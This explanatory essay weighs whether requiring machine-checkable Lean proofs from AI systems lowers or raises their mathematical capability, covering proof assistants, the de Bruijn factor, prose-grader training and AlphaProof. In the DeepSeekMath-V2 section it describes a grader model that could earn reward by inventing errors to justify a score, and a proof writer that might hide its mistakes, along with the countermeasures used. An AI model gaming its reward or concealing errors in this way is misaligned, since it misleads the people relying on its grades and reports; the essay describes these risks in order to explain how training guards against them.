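# Formally Verifiable Output from AI: Capability Tax or Capability Boost?

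## Proof checkers and what a requirement for checkable output asks for

Formally verifiable output can be checked for correctness by a computer using fixed rules, without relying on judgement. In mathematics, this means a formal proof, written in a language so strict that software can test every step against the rules of logic. Nearly all proofs in journals and textbooks are prose proofs, which mix ordinary language with formulas and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. Such a reader, or more recently a language model, must judge whether they are right.

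AI systems now write both informal and formal proofs well, as *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges even while warning against formalizing everything in a hurry. The dispute is over whether requiring formal proofs makes a system achieve less, which would be a capability tax, or more, which would be a capability boost. A journal or regulator considering whether to require machine-checkable work from AI needs to know which effect to expect and roughly how large it would be.

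### One theorem, from prose to the kernel

People and AI systems write and check formal proofs in software called proof assistants, such as Rocq, Isabelle and Mizar. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), the most popular with mathematicians is Lean, which the computer scientist Leo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013.

For example, the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even has a short prose proof. If a and b are even, then a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n. So a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is twice a whole number and therefore even.

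Here is the same theorem in Lean, adapted from Lean's own textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*:

```
def IsEven (a : Nat) : Prop := ∃ m, a = 2 * m

theorem even_plus_even {a b : Nat} (h1 : IsEven a) (h2 : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := h1
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := h2
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The top line defines a natural number a as even when there exists (∃) a number m with a = 2m. The next two lines, up to `:=`, are the formal statement that if a is even (assumption h1) and b is even (assumption h2), then a + b is even. Everything after `by` is the proof.

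The proof follows the prose closely. The first `obtain` splits the assumption h1 into a number m and the fact, named hm, that a = 2m; the second does the same for b, with a number n. The last line uses m + n as the number whose double is a + b, which leaves the equation a + b = 2(m + n) to prove. The command `rw`, short for rewrite, replaces a with 2m and b with 2n on the left, then expands the right using `Nat.mul_add`, the rule that x(y + z) = xy + xz. Both sides are then 2m + 2n, which completes the proof. If the last line had used m * n instead, the rewriting would have failed and Lean would have reported an error there.

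Someone writing a proof in prose wouldn't cite the distributive law here, but in Lean they have to name it or call an automatic procedure that finds it. This is a small example of the translation burden, and a research paper contains thousands of such steps.

Commands like `obtain` and `rw` are called tactics, and Lean's documentation describes them as instructions for constructing a proof term. The proof term is the actual proof, a single expression in Lean's core language. Lean passes it to the kernel, a small program at the centre of the system. In Lean a statement is a type, in the programming sense, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, so the kernel checks whether the term has that type. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, from a 2026 university course, explains that the tens of thousands of lines of code around the kernel may contain bugs without endangering the result,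 because whatever that code produces must still pass the kernel's check. The check is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the tactics.

Acceptance means only that the proof follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms that the file and its imports declare, according to *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference. An author can leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`, and Lean will continue as though the gap were filled. The command `#print axioms` reveals any such gap in a theorem or in the results it depends on, along with any assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is faithful, that is, whether it means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a plausible-looking statement of Fermat's Last Theorem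 that is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero. Kernels can also have bugs, and the Lean developer Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike in them in 2026 in *Riemann con leche*.

Checking a finished proof term usually takes little computation, even though finding the proof may take years. On the Lean kernel arena's *Test "mathlib"*, a public comparison of independent checkers, the fastest one checked the 112 million exported lines of Lean's main library in 63 seconds. This difference makes checkable output attractive for AI, since a system can produce many bad proofs if sorting them from the good ones takes almost no computation.

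### The library, the translator and the training loop

That main library is Mathlib, which Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started in 2017. Hales puts it at nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code, from over 700 contributors. Rothgang counts 28 maintainers in *Introduction to Mathlib*, and only they can accept a contribution. A new proof that needs Euclid's theorem on the infinity of primes cites it by its Mathlib name, as a paper would cite a textbook.

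*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Mathlib as covering most of undergraduate mathematics, much of graduate school and some research topics. Outside those areas, an author must first formalize the background concepts. Xena reports that in November 2026, just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, in Lean took over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The work needed for a formal proof therefore depends on the field as well as the difficulty of the argument, and an average over school-level competition problems can be a poor guide to the work needed in research.

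In autoformalization, an AI model translates informal text, such as a paper, into a formal language such as Lean. People previously did this by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to Hales. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its system had written in 11 days. Autoformalization includes translating both proofs and statements. Translating proofs can safely be left to the model because the kernel rejects invalid ones, but the kernel can't detect a mistranslated statement. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats autoformalization as a matter of specification and more than a change of notation. Taylor uses the term "semi-autoformalization" for work in which a person guides the definitions and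 statements and leaves the rest to the model.

A proof assistant can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes many attempts at each problem, an automatic verifier accepts or rejects each one, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. The verifier can be informal, such as a script that checks a numerical answer or a set of software tests for a programming task. But a script that checks only the answer will reward a wrong argument that reaches the right number. With Lean as the verifier, the reward depends on every step of the proof, but each training problem needs a formal statement before the model can attempt it.

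### Three requirements that people run together

"The AI must produce checkable output" can mean at least three things, and a system can meet any one of them without meeting the others.

The mildest reading of the requirement covers only the final output, which must come with a formal proof. The system can look for that proof by any method, such as sketching in prose, running numerical experiments or exploring a hunch, and translate the result at the end. The requirement then adds the work of translation and rules out results that the system can establish in prose but cannot formalize in Lean within its budget.

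A much stronger requirement is that the reasoning itself be formal. GPT-f, an early language-model prover, worked roughly this way. According to Jiang and colleagues, it searched for proofs by generating steps in the formal language Metamath, and a result counted only when Metamath's verifier had accepted the completed proof. A system that must reason formally has to express each idea in the formal language before using it. It can't sketch a proof informally first, so it loses much of the benefit of having read a great deal of informal mathematics. In return, it may get an exact check at each step instead of one at the end.

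The remaining demand is that every reward during training must come from a formal checker. The finished model can still answer in prose, but its training leaves out problems without a formal statement and skills that no checker can score, such as explaining an argument well or telling an interesting conjecture from a dull one.

Evidence about one of these demands is often weak evidence about another. If a model reasons badly when it has to think in Lean, that is evidence against requiring formal reasoning, but it may have little bearing on a rule that only asks for a Lean proof at the end. Outside mathematics, *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that every open-weight model tested reasoned and wrote worse when the prompt asked for structured output. Most of the lost accuracy came back when the model first answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second pass. The distinction between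 constraining the answer and constraining the thinking also applies to formal proofs, but the size of the loss does not carry over, because structured output is a far lighter demand.

### Measuring a tax or a boost

The word "tax" comes from AI safety. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike defined a performance tax as the performance lost by aligning a model, compared with an unaligned baseline, and distinguished it from the extra money and the extra time that alignment takes. *The case for a negative alignment tax* added the opposite possibility, that a safety property could make a system more capable. Both ideas apply directly to a requirement that AI output be formally verifiable.

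Fix a system, a set of problems and a total budget C that covers training as well as use. Let F(C) be the performance when the system may answer in any form, and V(C) the performance when its output must be checkable. Then

tax = F(C) − V(C).

If the tax is negative, the requirement is a boost of that size. One can also state the tax in money or compute. If the system needs $1.5 million under the requirement to match what it did for $1 million without it, the tax is 50 percent.

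The equal budget matters because comparing a small prover trained on Lean with a giant general model mostly measures the difference in size. Hidden help also distorts the figure. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts translated the problems by hand before Google DeepMind's AlphaProof began, and a strict accounting would include that labour in C.

Deciding what to count as performance is harder. In an invented example, a system that answers in prose attempts all 100 problems and gets 80 right, but neither the system nor its user can identify the correct answers. A second system, with the same budget, solves 60, certifies each answer with a formal proof of a statement that faithfully represents the problem, and declines the other 40. If performance means the number of problems solved, the proof requirement lowers it by 20 points.

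Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong answer −c, and a refusal 0. The prose system then scores 80 − 20c and the certifying system scores 60, so the two are equal at c = 1 and the prose system scores higher when c is smaller. Someone collecting ideas, who loses little from a wrong answer, should therefore prefer the prose system. The certifying system is better for someone who builds on the answers. If an argument needs ten of them and errors are independent, the chance that all ten prose answers are right is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent, whereas all ten certified answers would be right.

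The example is unfair to prose because real prose systems usually offer some way to tell which answers are likely to be right. If a second model, acting as grader, could pick out 60 of the prose answers with only one error among them, a certificate would add very little for most purposes. The example also assumes that uncertified answers are discarded. Suppose instead that the user receives the other 40 answers too, marked as uncertified, and that the 60 certified problems are all among the 80 that prose solves correctly. The user then has 60 certain results and 40 doubtful ones, half of them right, and has lost no solutions, provided that the extra work of certifying fits in the same budget. Much of the apparent loss from requiring formal proof may therefore come from discarding the uncertified answers.

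### Where the two views part

People who expect a capability tax argue that using a formal language adds work to every problem and cuts the system off from most written mathematics. They conclude that the system will solve fewer problems on the same budget, and that a developer required to produce checkable output will fall behind one who isn't.

Those who expect a boost think an exact checker is ideal for training a system and filtering its output, because it accepts no faulty step and can grade millions of attempts. They expect the gains from training and searching against such a checker to outweigh the effort of translating work into a form it can check.

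Part of the disagreement is about the learning signal. A kernel provides reliable grading, which helps if a shortage of it is holding AI mathematics back. The kernel's exactness adds little if graders of prose are already good enough, or if too few interesting problems have formal statements.

The sides also disagree about how many problems a system can solve in prose but not in Lean. This gap can be measured, but the figures are out of date within months. Most of the argument would end if the gap were only two points, while the benefits of any certificate would be hard-pressed to outweigh a gap of 50.

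The size of the capability tax also depends on whether a system can find a proof in prose and formalize it afterwards without much loss. If it can, the tax is only the work of translation. In 2026, it was common to solve problems first and formalize the proofs separately, but many results were not fully formalized. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, around 45 percent came with some Lean code, by Xena's account. A strict requirement for checkable output would have held back most of the papers, at least for a while.

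Finally, people value the certificate differently. Three of the OpenAI papers without Lean code have since failed because of a sign error, which a kernel always catches but a referee may miss. But that is a small number so far out of several hundred papers, and whether it justifies the effort of formalizing the rest depends on what people intend to build on them.

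## The case that checkable output is a tax

People who expect a tax start from the training data. Language models are pretrained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and nearly all the mathematics in that text is prose, from textbooks and lecture notes to research papers and forum answers. *Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning by language models, concludes that prose suits these models much better than formal proof does. Someone writing a proof in prose can skip a step and leave the reader to fill it in, but in Lean every expression needs the right type, and one small error can make the whole proof fail.

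### Little to read, and little to learn from failure

Formal text is scarce. Asperti and colleagues estimate that the available collections of formal proofs are several orders of magnitude smaller than those of program code. If a line averages ten words, Mathlib's 2.5 million lines contain perhaps 25 million words, about as much text as 250 books.

More text wouldn't be enough, in their view, because a model can learn little from a failed formal proof. A program with a bug may still pass most of its tests, and the failed tests help locate the fault. But one wrong tactic makes a proof invalid, and repairing it may mean reorganizing the whole argument. Proof assistants also tend to work backwards, splitting the goal into smaller goals, whereas prose usually moves forward from assumptions to conclusion, which is easier for language models.

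A proof in Lean also has to cite existing theorems by their exact names, and Lean's library, Mathlib, is far too large to fit in a prompt. Developers therefore often add a search program that picks out a few likely theorems. If the program misses the right one, the model has to prove that theorem again or find a way around it.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) roughly measures how often a model fails in Lean even though its mathematics is sound. Claude models attempted about 17,800 theorems, mainly in algebra, inequalities and number theory. They wrote each step in both prose and Lean, and never saw Lean's response. In just over a third of the failed attempts, the first failure was in the formalization, such as a rewrite in the wrong direction or an automatic tactic that couldn't close the goal. Another model reviewed samples of these steps and judged between 77 and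 93 percent of them mathematically sound, depending on the type of failure. A prover that can read Lean's error messages will fix many of these mistakes, but doing so takes more computation.

Several of these obstacles may be temporary. Asperti and colleagues see no deep reason why a model must build a proof one tactic at a time, and they suggest a more declarative style, in which the proof states its intermediate claims in order, as prose does. The shortage of formal text is also easing. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September 2026 is five times as long as Mathlib. Later models may learn less from machine-written proofs than from a carefully organized library, but developers can produce such proofs in any quantity.

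The fit between models and prose has a drawback, too. Asperti and colleagues describe the aim of a model writing prose as "plausibility by association", which also describes what goes wrong when a model writes a convincing proof of something false.

### The de Bruijn factor

Formal proofs are usually longer than prose proofs, and the de Bruijn factor measures by how much:

de Bruijn factor = length of the formal proof ÷ length of the prose proof.

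The de Bruijn factor is named after N. G. de Bruijn, who created Automath, one of the earliest formal proof systems. *Univalent Foundations and the UniMath Library* (2017) quotes him calling it the "loss factor" and putting it at "something like 10 or 20". He also observed that it stayed constant over the course of translating a book. If that holds generally, advanced mathematics takes more work to formalize only in proportion to its length.

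Asperti and colleagues report that estimates for modern systems often fall between 5 and 10, but individual cases vary widely. *Irrationality and Transcendence Criteria for Infinite Series in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) gives factors of about 13, 21 and 25 for three formalizations of published number theory, and explains that the original proofs had left out many intermediate arguments. The measure is crude because it depends as much on the detail in the original prose as on the formal language, so a terse paper produces a higher factor than a detailed textbook. *Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations Using Isabelle/HOL* (2020) calls it "highly inexact" for this reason, and cites a usual range of 3 to 6 alongside one proof where it reached at least 20.

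A formal proof can also have many more parts than the prose version. The prose proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result in additive combinatorics, runs to about 13,000 words and has 17 labelled theorems, lemmas and the like. According to *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026), the Lean version has at least 910 separate declarations. Even if we also count the 67 numbered formulas and some 20 definitions in the prose, the Lean version has about nine times as many parts, and its author has to name and state each one.

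Longer outputs take an AI system more computation. In a hypothetical example, a model has enough compute for 100 attempts at a prose proof, and each attempt has a 2 percent chance of being correct. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 percent. If a formal attempt is seven times as long, the same compute allows only 14. Even if each attempt is just as likely to succeed, the chance of solving the problem falls to 25 percent.

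That calculation applies to a system that does all its work in Lean. A model that reasons in prose first may use most of its tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before it begins the final proof. Suppose it uses 100,000 tokens on reasoning and 5,000 on a prose proof. A formal proof seven times as long raises the total from 105,000 to 135,000, an increase of 29 percent. If Lean rejects the first two drafts and the model rewrites the whole proof each time, the total is 205,000, nearly double the total with a prose proof. The de Bruijn factor is therefore a much stronger objection to reasoning in Lean than to writing only the final proof in it.

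A formal proof can also be shorter than the paper it formalizes. The proof in *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) is slightly shorter than the original paper, even though 53 of its 240 lines prove things that the paper left out. The formalizers credit Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that automatically searches for proofs of small steps, and earlier formalizations of the background theory.

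### Missing definitions

Much research mathematics has no such background to build on. In *Accelerating mathematics*, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard writes that Mathlib lacks "literally hundreds of the definitions used in modern day mathematics", and that other proof assistants have the same problem. A long proof takes more work, but a theorem that depends on a missing definition can't be attempted at all, because nobody can state it in Lean until someone supplies the definition.

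Early successes with Lean hid this problem. Many of them were on questions posed by Paul Erdős, which Buzzard points out are always easy to state, though they may be hard to solve. The solutions that AI systems found with Lean's help were typically a page or two long and used no advanced machinery. A high success rate on such questions is therefore weak evidence of how well AI systems would do in a field like algebraic geometry.

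In the same post, Buzzard presents proof assistants as a solution to AI hallucinations in mathematics, but complains that their libraries limit what they can do. The post predates the large AI formalizations of autumn 2026, which suggest that models can now write much of the missing material themselves. Later proofs can reuse a definition once it is written, so a tax measured on the first paper in a field will overstate the tax on the tenth. It is harder to speed up the maintainers' review of whether each new definition captures the intended concept.

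### Why the laboratories left Lean in 2025

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both attempted the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems with systems that worked in prose, though only Google DeepMind took part officially. Its 2024 systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had reached silver-medal standard, but the problems had to be translated into formal language by hand and the computation took two to three days. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) stress that the new system worked "end-to-end in natural language". It started from the official problem descriptions, finished within the contestants' 4.5-hour limit, and earned a gold-medal score.

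OpenAI matched that score, also without Lean. About two months before announcing its result, the company had turned down an invitation to a formal version of the contest. OpenAI's Noam Brown explained that it had been focusing on "general reasoning in natural language without the constraints of Lean" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The two explanations describe different drawbacks of using Lean. Google DeepMind had got rid of slow computation and human translators. OpenAI wanted methods that would also work outside mathematics, and practice with Lean's syntax does little to improve a model's reasoning about law or medicine. Neither company reported a test in which the same model did worse because it had to use Lean. The underlying models had also improved a great deal between the two contests, so the change of language alone can't explain the step from silver to gold.

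Neither company gave up on formal proof. Luong and Lockhart wrote that work on AlphaProof was continuing and that they expected future systems to combine fluent prose with verified reasoning. By October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company was publishing Lean formalizations alongside new results. It had returned to Lean to check mathematics that its model had produced.

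### Is checking really easier than proving?

Another argument for moving from formal to informal work is strategic. General-purpose models improve so quickly that a technique built around a small, specialized prover may be obsolete within a year, much as GPT-3 overtook many specialized language tools. As long as prose methods keep improving with more computing power, the developers of the largest models have little reason to do the extra work of using a formal language. They may eventually need one if prose stops providing a reliable enough training signal. Building good translation between Lean and prose in both directions would be painful, but they would only have to do it once.

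The same argument casts doubt on the common assumption that checking a proof is easier than finding one. In theory it is far easier, because the time needed to check a formal proof grows moderately with its length, while the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially. But mathematicians regularly find proofs hundreds of pages long, which they could not do by searching blindly, so the theoretical comparison may be a poor guide to the problems people actually solve. A language model may also have no advantage at checking. Its training data contains a vast number of proofs but few detailed critiques of them, because mathematicians tend to point out each other's errors in conversation.

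In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 ranked second among 11 systems at writing undergraduate-level proofs, but it caught only 38 percent of the flawed proofs it judged.

This doubt weakens the case for a tax. It applies to models that judge prose, whereas a kernel checks a finished formal proof quickly and exactly. If models judge prose poorly, a system that works in prose has no reliable training signal, which is a reason to use Lean. The case for a tax is much stronger if someone can train a model to judge prose well.

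### Training with a grader instead of a proof assistant

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek published a detailed method for doing so in November 2025. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) notes that models trained on final answers often declare invalid proofs valid. To address this, DeepSeek first trained a grader and then used it to train the model that writes proofs.

They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. They used reinforcement learning to train the grader to list the flaws in a proof and then score it. The reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the grader's score and s the mathematician's, so the reward was higher when the two scores were closer.

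A grader can earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while inventing the errors that supposedly justify the score. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a second model, which they call a meta-verifier. Mathematicians rated a sample of the grader's critiques, and the meta-verifier learned from those ratings to judge whether the errors identified in a critique were real and justified the score. The researchers then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so inventing errors lowered the reward. The average rating of the grader's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of scoring accuracy, but those ratings came from the same meta-verifier that had helped to train the grader.

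Next came the proof writer, which has to produce a proof and an assessment of that proof. Let g be the grader's score for the proof, s the score the writer gives itself, and q the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. Provided that the output follows the required format, the reward is

R = 0.76g + 0.24q(1 − |s − g|).

Suppose the proof is wrong, so g = 0. A writer that claims a perfect score (s = 1) gets nothing. One that admits failure (s = 0) and correctly identifies the error (q = 1) gets 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns the full 1. The writer therefore scores higher by admitting an error than by hiding it, and highest by fixing it.

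As the writer improved, its mistakes became subtler and expert labels more expensive. Shao and colleagues then had the grader analyse each new proof many times and used votes from the meta-verifier to decide whether the reported problems were real. A proof received the lowest score if enough confirmed analyses agreed on it, and a label of 1 if no analysis found a genuine problem. The remaining cases were discarded or sent to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Its weakness is that if every analysis misses an error, the flawed proof enters the training data labelled as correct.

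Mathematicians judged the final results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The Putnam problems had been public for almost a year by then, so that result is less convincing than one on new problems would be. Still, the method shows that a model can learn to write difficult proofs without a proof assistant, though not that a proof assistant would have held the model back. Shao and colleagues mention that another system, Seed-Prover, solved five of the same six Olympiad problems in a formal language.

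Grading prose proofs also takes a lot of compute. On the hardest problems, DeepSeek's system starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 analyses of each. It then refines the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passes all 64 checks. If an analysis is about as long as a proof, the system generates about 64 times as much text to check proofs as to write them, which is far more than a de Bruijn factor of 5 or 10. A Lean prover may also make many failed attempts, so this doesn't settle which approach uses less compute, but any estimate of the tax has to include the compute used to grade prose.

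### Prose provers in 2026

Other groups soon built on DeepSeek's work. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) applies the same cycle of writing, grading and refining to a model with 30 billion parameters, compared with 685 billion for DeepSeek's. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used a model with only 4 billion. They point out that DeepSeek's procedure was costly and needed human judgement at several stages. They first trained their model to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. They then trained it further, using a small model to grade its work against marking schemes that Gemini 3 Pro had written for each problem. With up to two million tokens per problem, it came close to Gemini 3 Pro on a set of Olympiad-style proofs.

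Grading more advanced mathematics still required experts. Kong and colleagues trained a grader for undergraduate and doctoral-level proofs on roughly 2,000 expert annotations, and rewarded it for critiques that agreed with the experts'. They accept a proof only if the grader approves it on all eight readings.

The best test of the approach so far was the 2026 Olympiad, because its problems were new. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's entry, which used no formal prover and scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal threshold. The team largely kept DeepSeek's reward but dropped the part for self-assessment. During the search, the system accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 separate judgements.

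The graders scored the system slightly too high, and only on the two problems it failed to solve. They estimated its total at about 32 points, and a separate jury of models that marked the proofs after the contest made the same mistake. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the models share. If each of 16 graders had an independent 30 percent chance of missing an error, the chance that all of them missed it would be less than one in a hundred million. But if they all miss it for the same reason, 16 graders are no better than one. A kernel doesn't have the same blind spot, so it would be a useful check even for a system that does all its reasoning in prose.

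Lean can also help train the graders. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Lean's verdicts on their paired proofs to label the prose steps, after removing the failures that came only from formalization. A 4-billion-parameter grader trained on these labels marked every step correctly in 75 percent of the proofs in a held-out set, up from 48 percent before training. With the same amount of training on human labels, it reached 60 percent. The held-out set came from the same Lean-based procedure, which probably favoured the Lean-trained grader, but that grader also did better on three of four outside tests. It reads and writes only prose, so its users get some of the benefit of a proof assistant without producing formal proofs.

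## The case that checkable output is a boost

The best-known case for a boost predates the success of prose provers. In *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024) argued that training on prose would become harder as the mathematics became more advanced, because good data would run out and nobody could grade the results. NuminaMath, a prose model that won a 2024 contest by solving 29 of 50 high-school problems, had learned from 860,000 problems with worked solutions. Nobody can collect a comparable set for research mathematics, where a new problem has few similar ones online. Grading also gets harder, because advanced mathematics consists mostly of proofs. Yang and colleagues point out that almost all problems in the AIME, an American school competition, have numerical answers that a script can mark, while none of the Millennium Prize Problems do.

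In their view, a proof assistant could relieve both shortages. It grades any formal proof automatically, and each proof it accepts can become training data. They compare this to chess and Go, where programs improved by playing under fixed rules, though they concede that mathematics is harder because it has infinitely many possible moves.

Competition problems soon turned out not to require formal reasoning, which Yang and colleagues had called "indispensable" for the next stage of AI mathematics. Like the DeepSeek and NVIDIA systems, the model in MiniMax's *MaxProof* learned from a grader that reads prose, and it passed the human gold-medal thresholds on the 2025 International Olympiad and the 2026 USA Olympiad. But Yang and colleagues also described the formal and informal approaches as complementary, and a checker may help even a system that does not need one.

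In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy made a more ambitious argument, that AI systems could learn general reasoning in mathematics and computer science by translating existing texts into formal language. In 2022 Szegedy and others tested language models as translators. According to Yang and colleagues, the models correctly formalized about 30 percent of competition-level statements after seeing fewer than five examples. If translation works well enough, a Lean prover can draw problems from any mathematics textbook.

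Harmonic, Axiom and Math Inc. have built businesses around formal proof, so they have a commercial interest in the claim that it makes AI stronger. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Harmonic's Aristotle performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad, and that Axiom's AxiomProver solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition as well as an open research conjecture in algebra. However, the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent also solved all 12 Putnam problems, and *Turing Agent* (2026) describes it as a general coding agent with access to Lean, theorem search and other reasoning tools. That result is stronger evidence for using Lean than for buying a specialized prover.

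### What an exact checker makes possible

To reward prose proofs, DeepSeek needed mathematicians' scores, a trained grader, and another model to check the grader. A developer who uses Lean needs none of these. The simplest way to train with Lean is expert iteration, in which a model attempts a set of unsolved problems, trains on the proofs that Lean accepts, and tries the remaining problems again. Yang and colleagues report that the gains tend to fade after a few rounds. The model learns nothing from problems it never solves, so the developer has to keep finding problems of the right difficulty.

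Lean can check a proof without an answer key, which makes training problems easier to find. A system can try to prove both a statement and its negation, and it learns something if either attempt succeeds. Developers can therefore train it on invented statements that nobody has proved or disproved.

A checker can also stop a search from building on an invalid step. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a model picks a good step 80 percent of the time. If it writes the whole proof without feedback, the chance that every step is good is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. Now suppose half of the bad steps are invalid, so Lean rejects them and the model tries again. Each accepted step is then good 89 percent of the time (0.8/0.9), and the chance of a complete proof rises to about 9 percent.

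The other bad steps in this example are valid but don't lead to a proof. Lean can't detect such steps, and they are common in practice. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) found that 18 percent of otherwise valid tactics in one run led back to a goal that the prover was already trying to prove. The program discards these loops, but only a good model can recognize subtler dead ends.

When a proof fails, Lean reports where it failed and often what remained to be proved. This partly answers the objection that a model can learn little from a failed formal proof. COPRA, one of the systems that Yang and colleagues review, puts the error messages and a record of earlier mistakes into the model's prompt. APOLLO uses the messages to find the broken part of a proof and repairs only that part, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026).

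Exact checking also makes it easier to divide work among many AI agents. One agent can write the main argument and leave the proof of each lemma as a `sorry`. Lean then confirms that the theorem follows from the lemmas before anyone has proved them. Other agents can prove the lemmas separately without rereading each other's work. In a prose proof, each unchecked lemma adds to the risk that the whole argument is wrong. Agents still have to agree on definitions, because Lean will accept correct proofs about the wrong concept. *Turing Agent* mentions a system called Theo that tests each new definition by trying to prove simple facts about it.

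### How AlphaProof learned

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined most of these methods. The company announced it in July 2024 and published the details in *Nature* in November 2025.

*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that Google DeepMind first built a large library of formal problems of varying difficulty by fine-tuning its Gemini model to translate about a million problems from prose into Lean. Mistranslations do little harm at this stage, because a mistranslated problem is usually still a precise statement that the system can try to prove or disprove.

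AlphaProof's language model suggests tactics for proving the remaining goals, and Lean runs each tactic immediately. The search program discards the tactics that fail and adds the new goals produced by the others to a tree. Only one of the alternative tactics for a goal has to work, but when a tactic splits a goal into parts, as induction does with its base case and inductive step, AlphaProof has to prove every part. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it works first on the part that looks hardest, because the proof isn't finished until the longest branch is.

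The system also learns to estimate how far each goal is from a complete proof. In Kripner and Straka's open-source prover, which closely follows AlphaProof's design, the reward for a proof is

r = −d,

where d is the depth of the proof tree. If induction leaves a base case that takes one more tactic and an inductive step that takes four, the depth is 1 + 4 = 5 and the reward is −5. The prover therefore earns more for short proofs, and more for splitting a problem into parts than for working through it in one long chain.

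AlphaProof trained on each proof or disproof it found, then moved on to harder problems. It worked through millions of problems in the weeks before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. During the contest, it also generated variations of each problem and trained on those until it could solve the original. Rute (2024) relays examples of these variations from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, such as proving a statement only for even numbers or only for numbers below some limit. No one had written solutions to the variations, so this training depended on an automatic checker.

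AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system with its own formal language, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

Besides the Lean checker, AlphaProof relied on a pretrained language model, a million problems written by people and days of computation. For problems that required an answer, informal systems also helped find it before AlphaProof proved it correct. The Olympiad result shows that the combination was powerful, but not how much of the score came from Lean.

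### What error messages added to Goedel-Prover-V2

*Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang et al., 2025) comes closer to answering that question. It tests the same prover with and without Lean's feedback, and its models, code and data are public. Unlike AlphaProof, the prover writes a complete proof before Lean checks anything. If the proof fails, the prover receives the errors and revises it.

Lin and colleagues started with general models of 8 and 32 billion parameters and trained them to imitate proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 671-billion-parameter prover. They then added examples of failed proofs with corrections. To get more problems of suitable difficulty, they extracted unproved goals from failed attempts and added both the goals and their negations to the training problems. A language model also wrote easier versions of problems the prover had failed and harder versions of those it had solved.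 During reinforcement learning, half of the tasks were to write a proof from scratch and half were to repair one. The researchers used only problems that the prover solved sometimes, but no more than 75 percent of the time.

This training made the model's attempts too similar. Its success rate on a single attempt rose, but its pass@32, the share of problems solved by at least one of 32 attempts, fell. Lin and colleagues restored some variety by averaging the trained weights θ with the original weights θ₀, using (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ for some α between 0 and 1. The averaging doesn't depend on Lean, but it contributed to the final score.

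The tests used MiniF2F, a set of school-competition problems, and PutnamBench, which has 644 harder problems from the Putnam competition. With two rounds of correction, the larger model solved 90.4 percent of MiniF2F problems within 32 attempts (pass@32), up from 88.1 percent, and 57 PutnamBench problems, up from 43.

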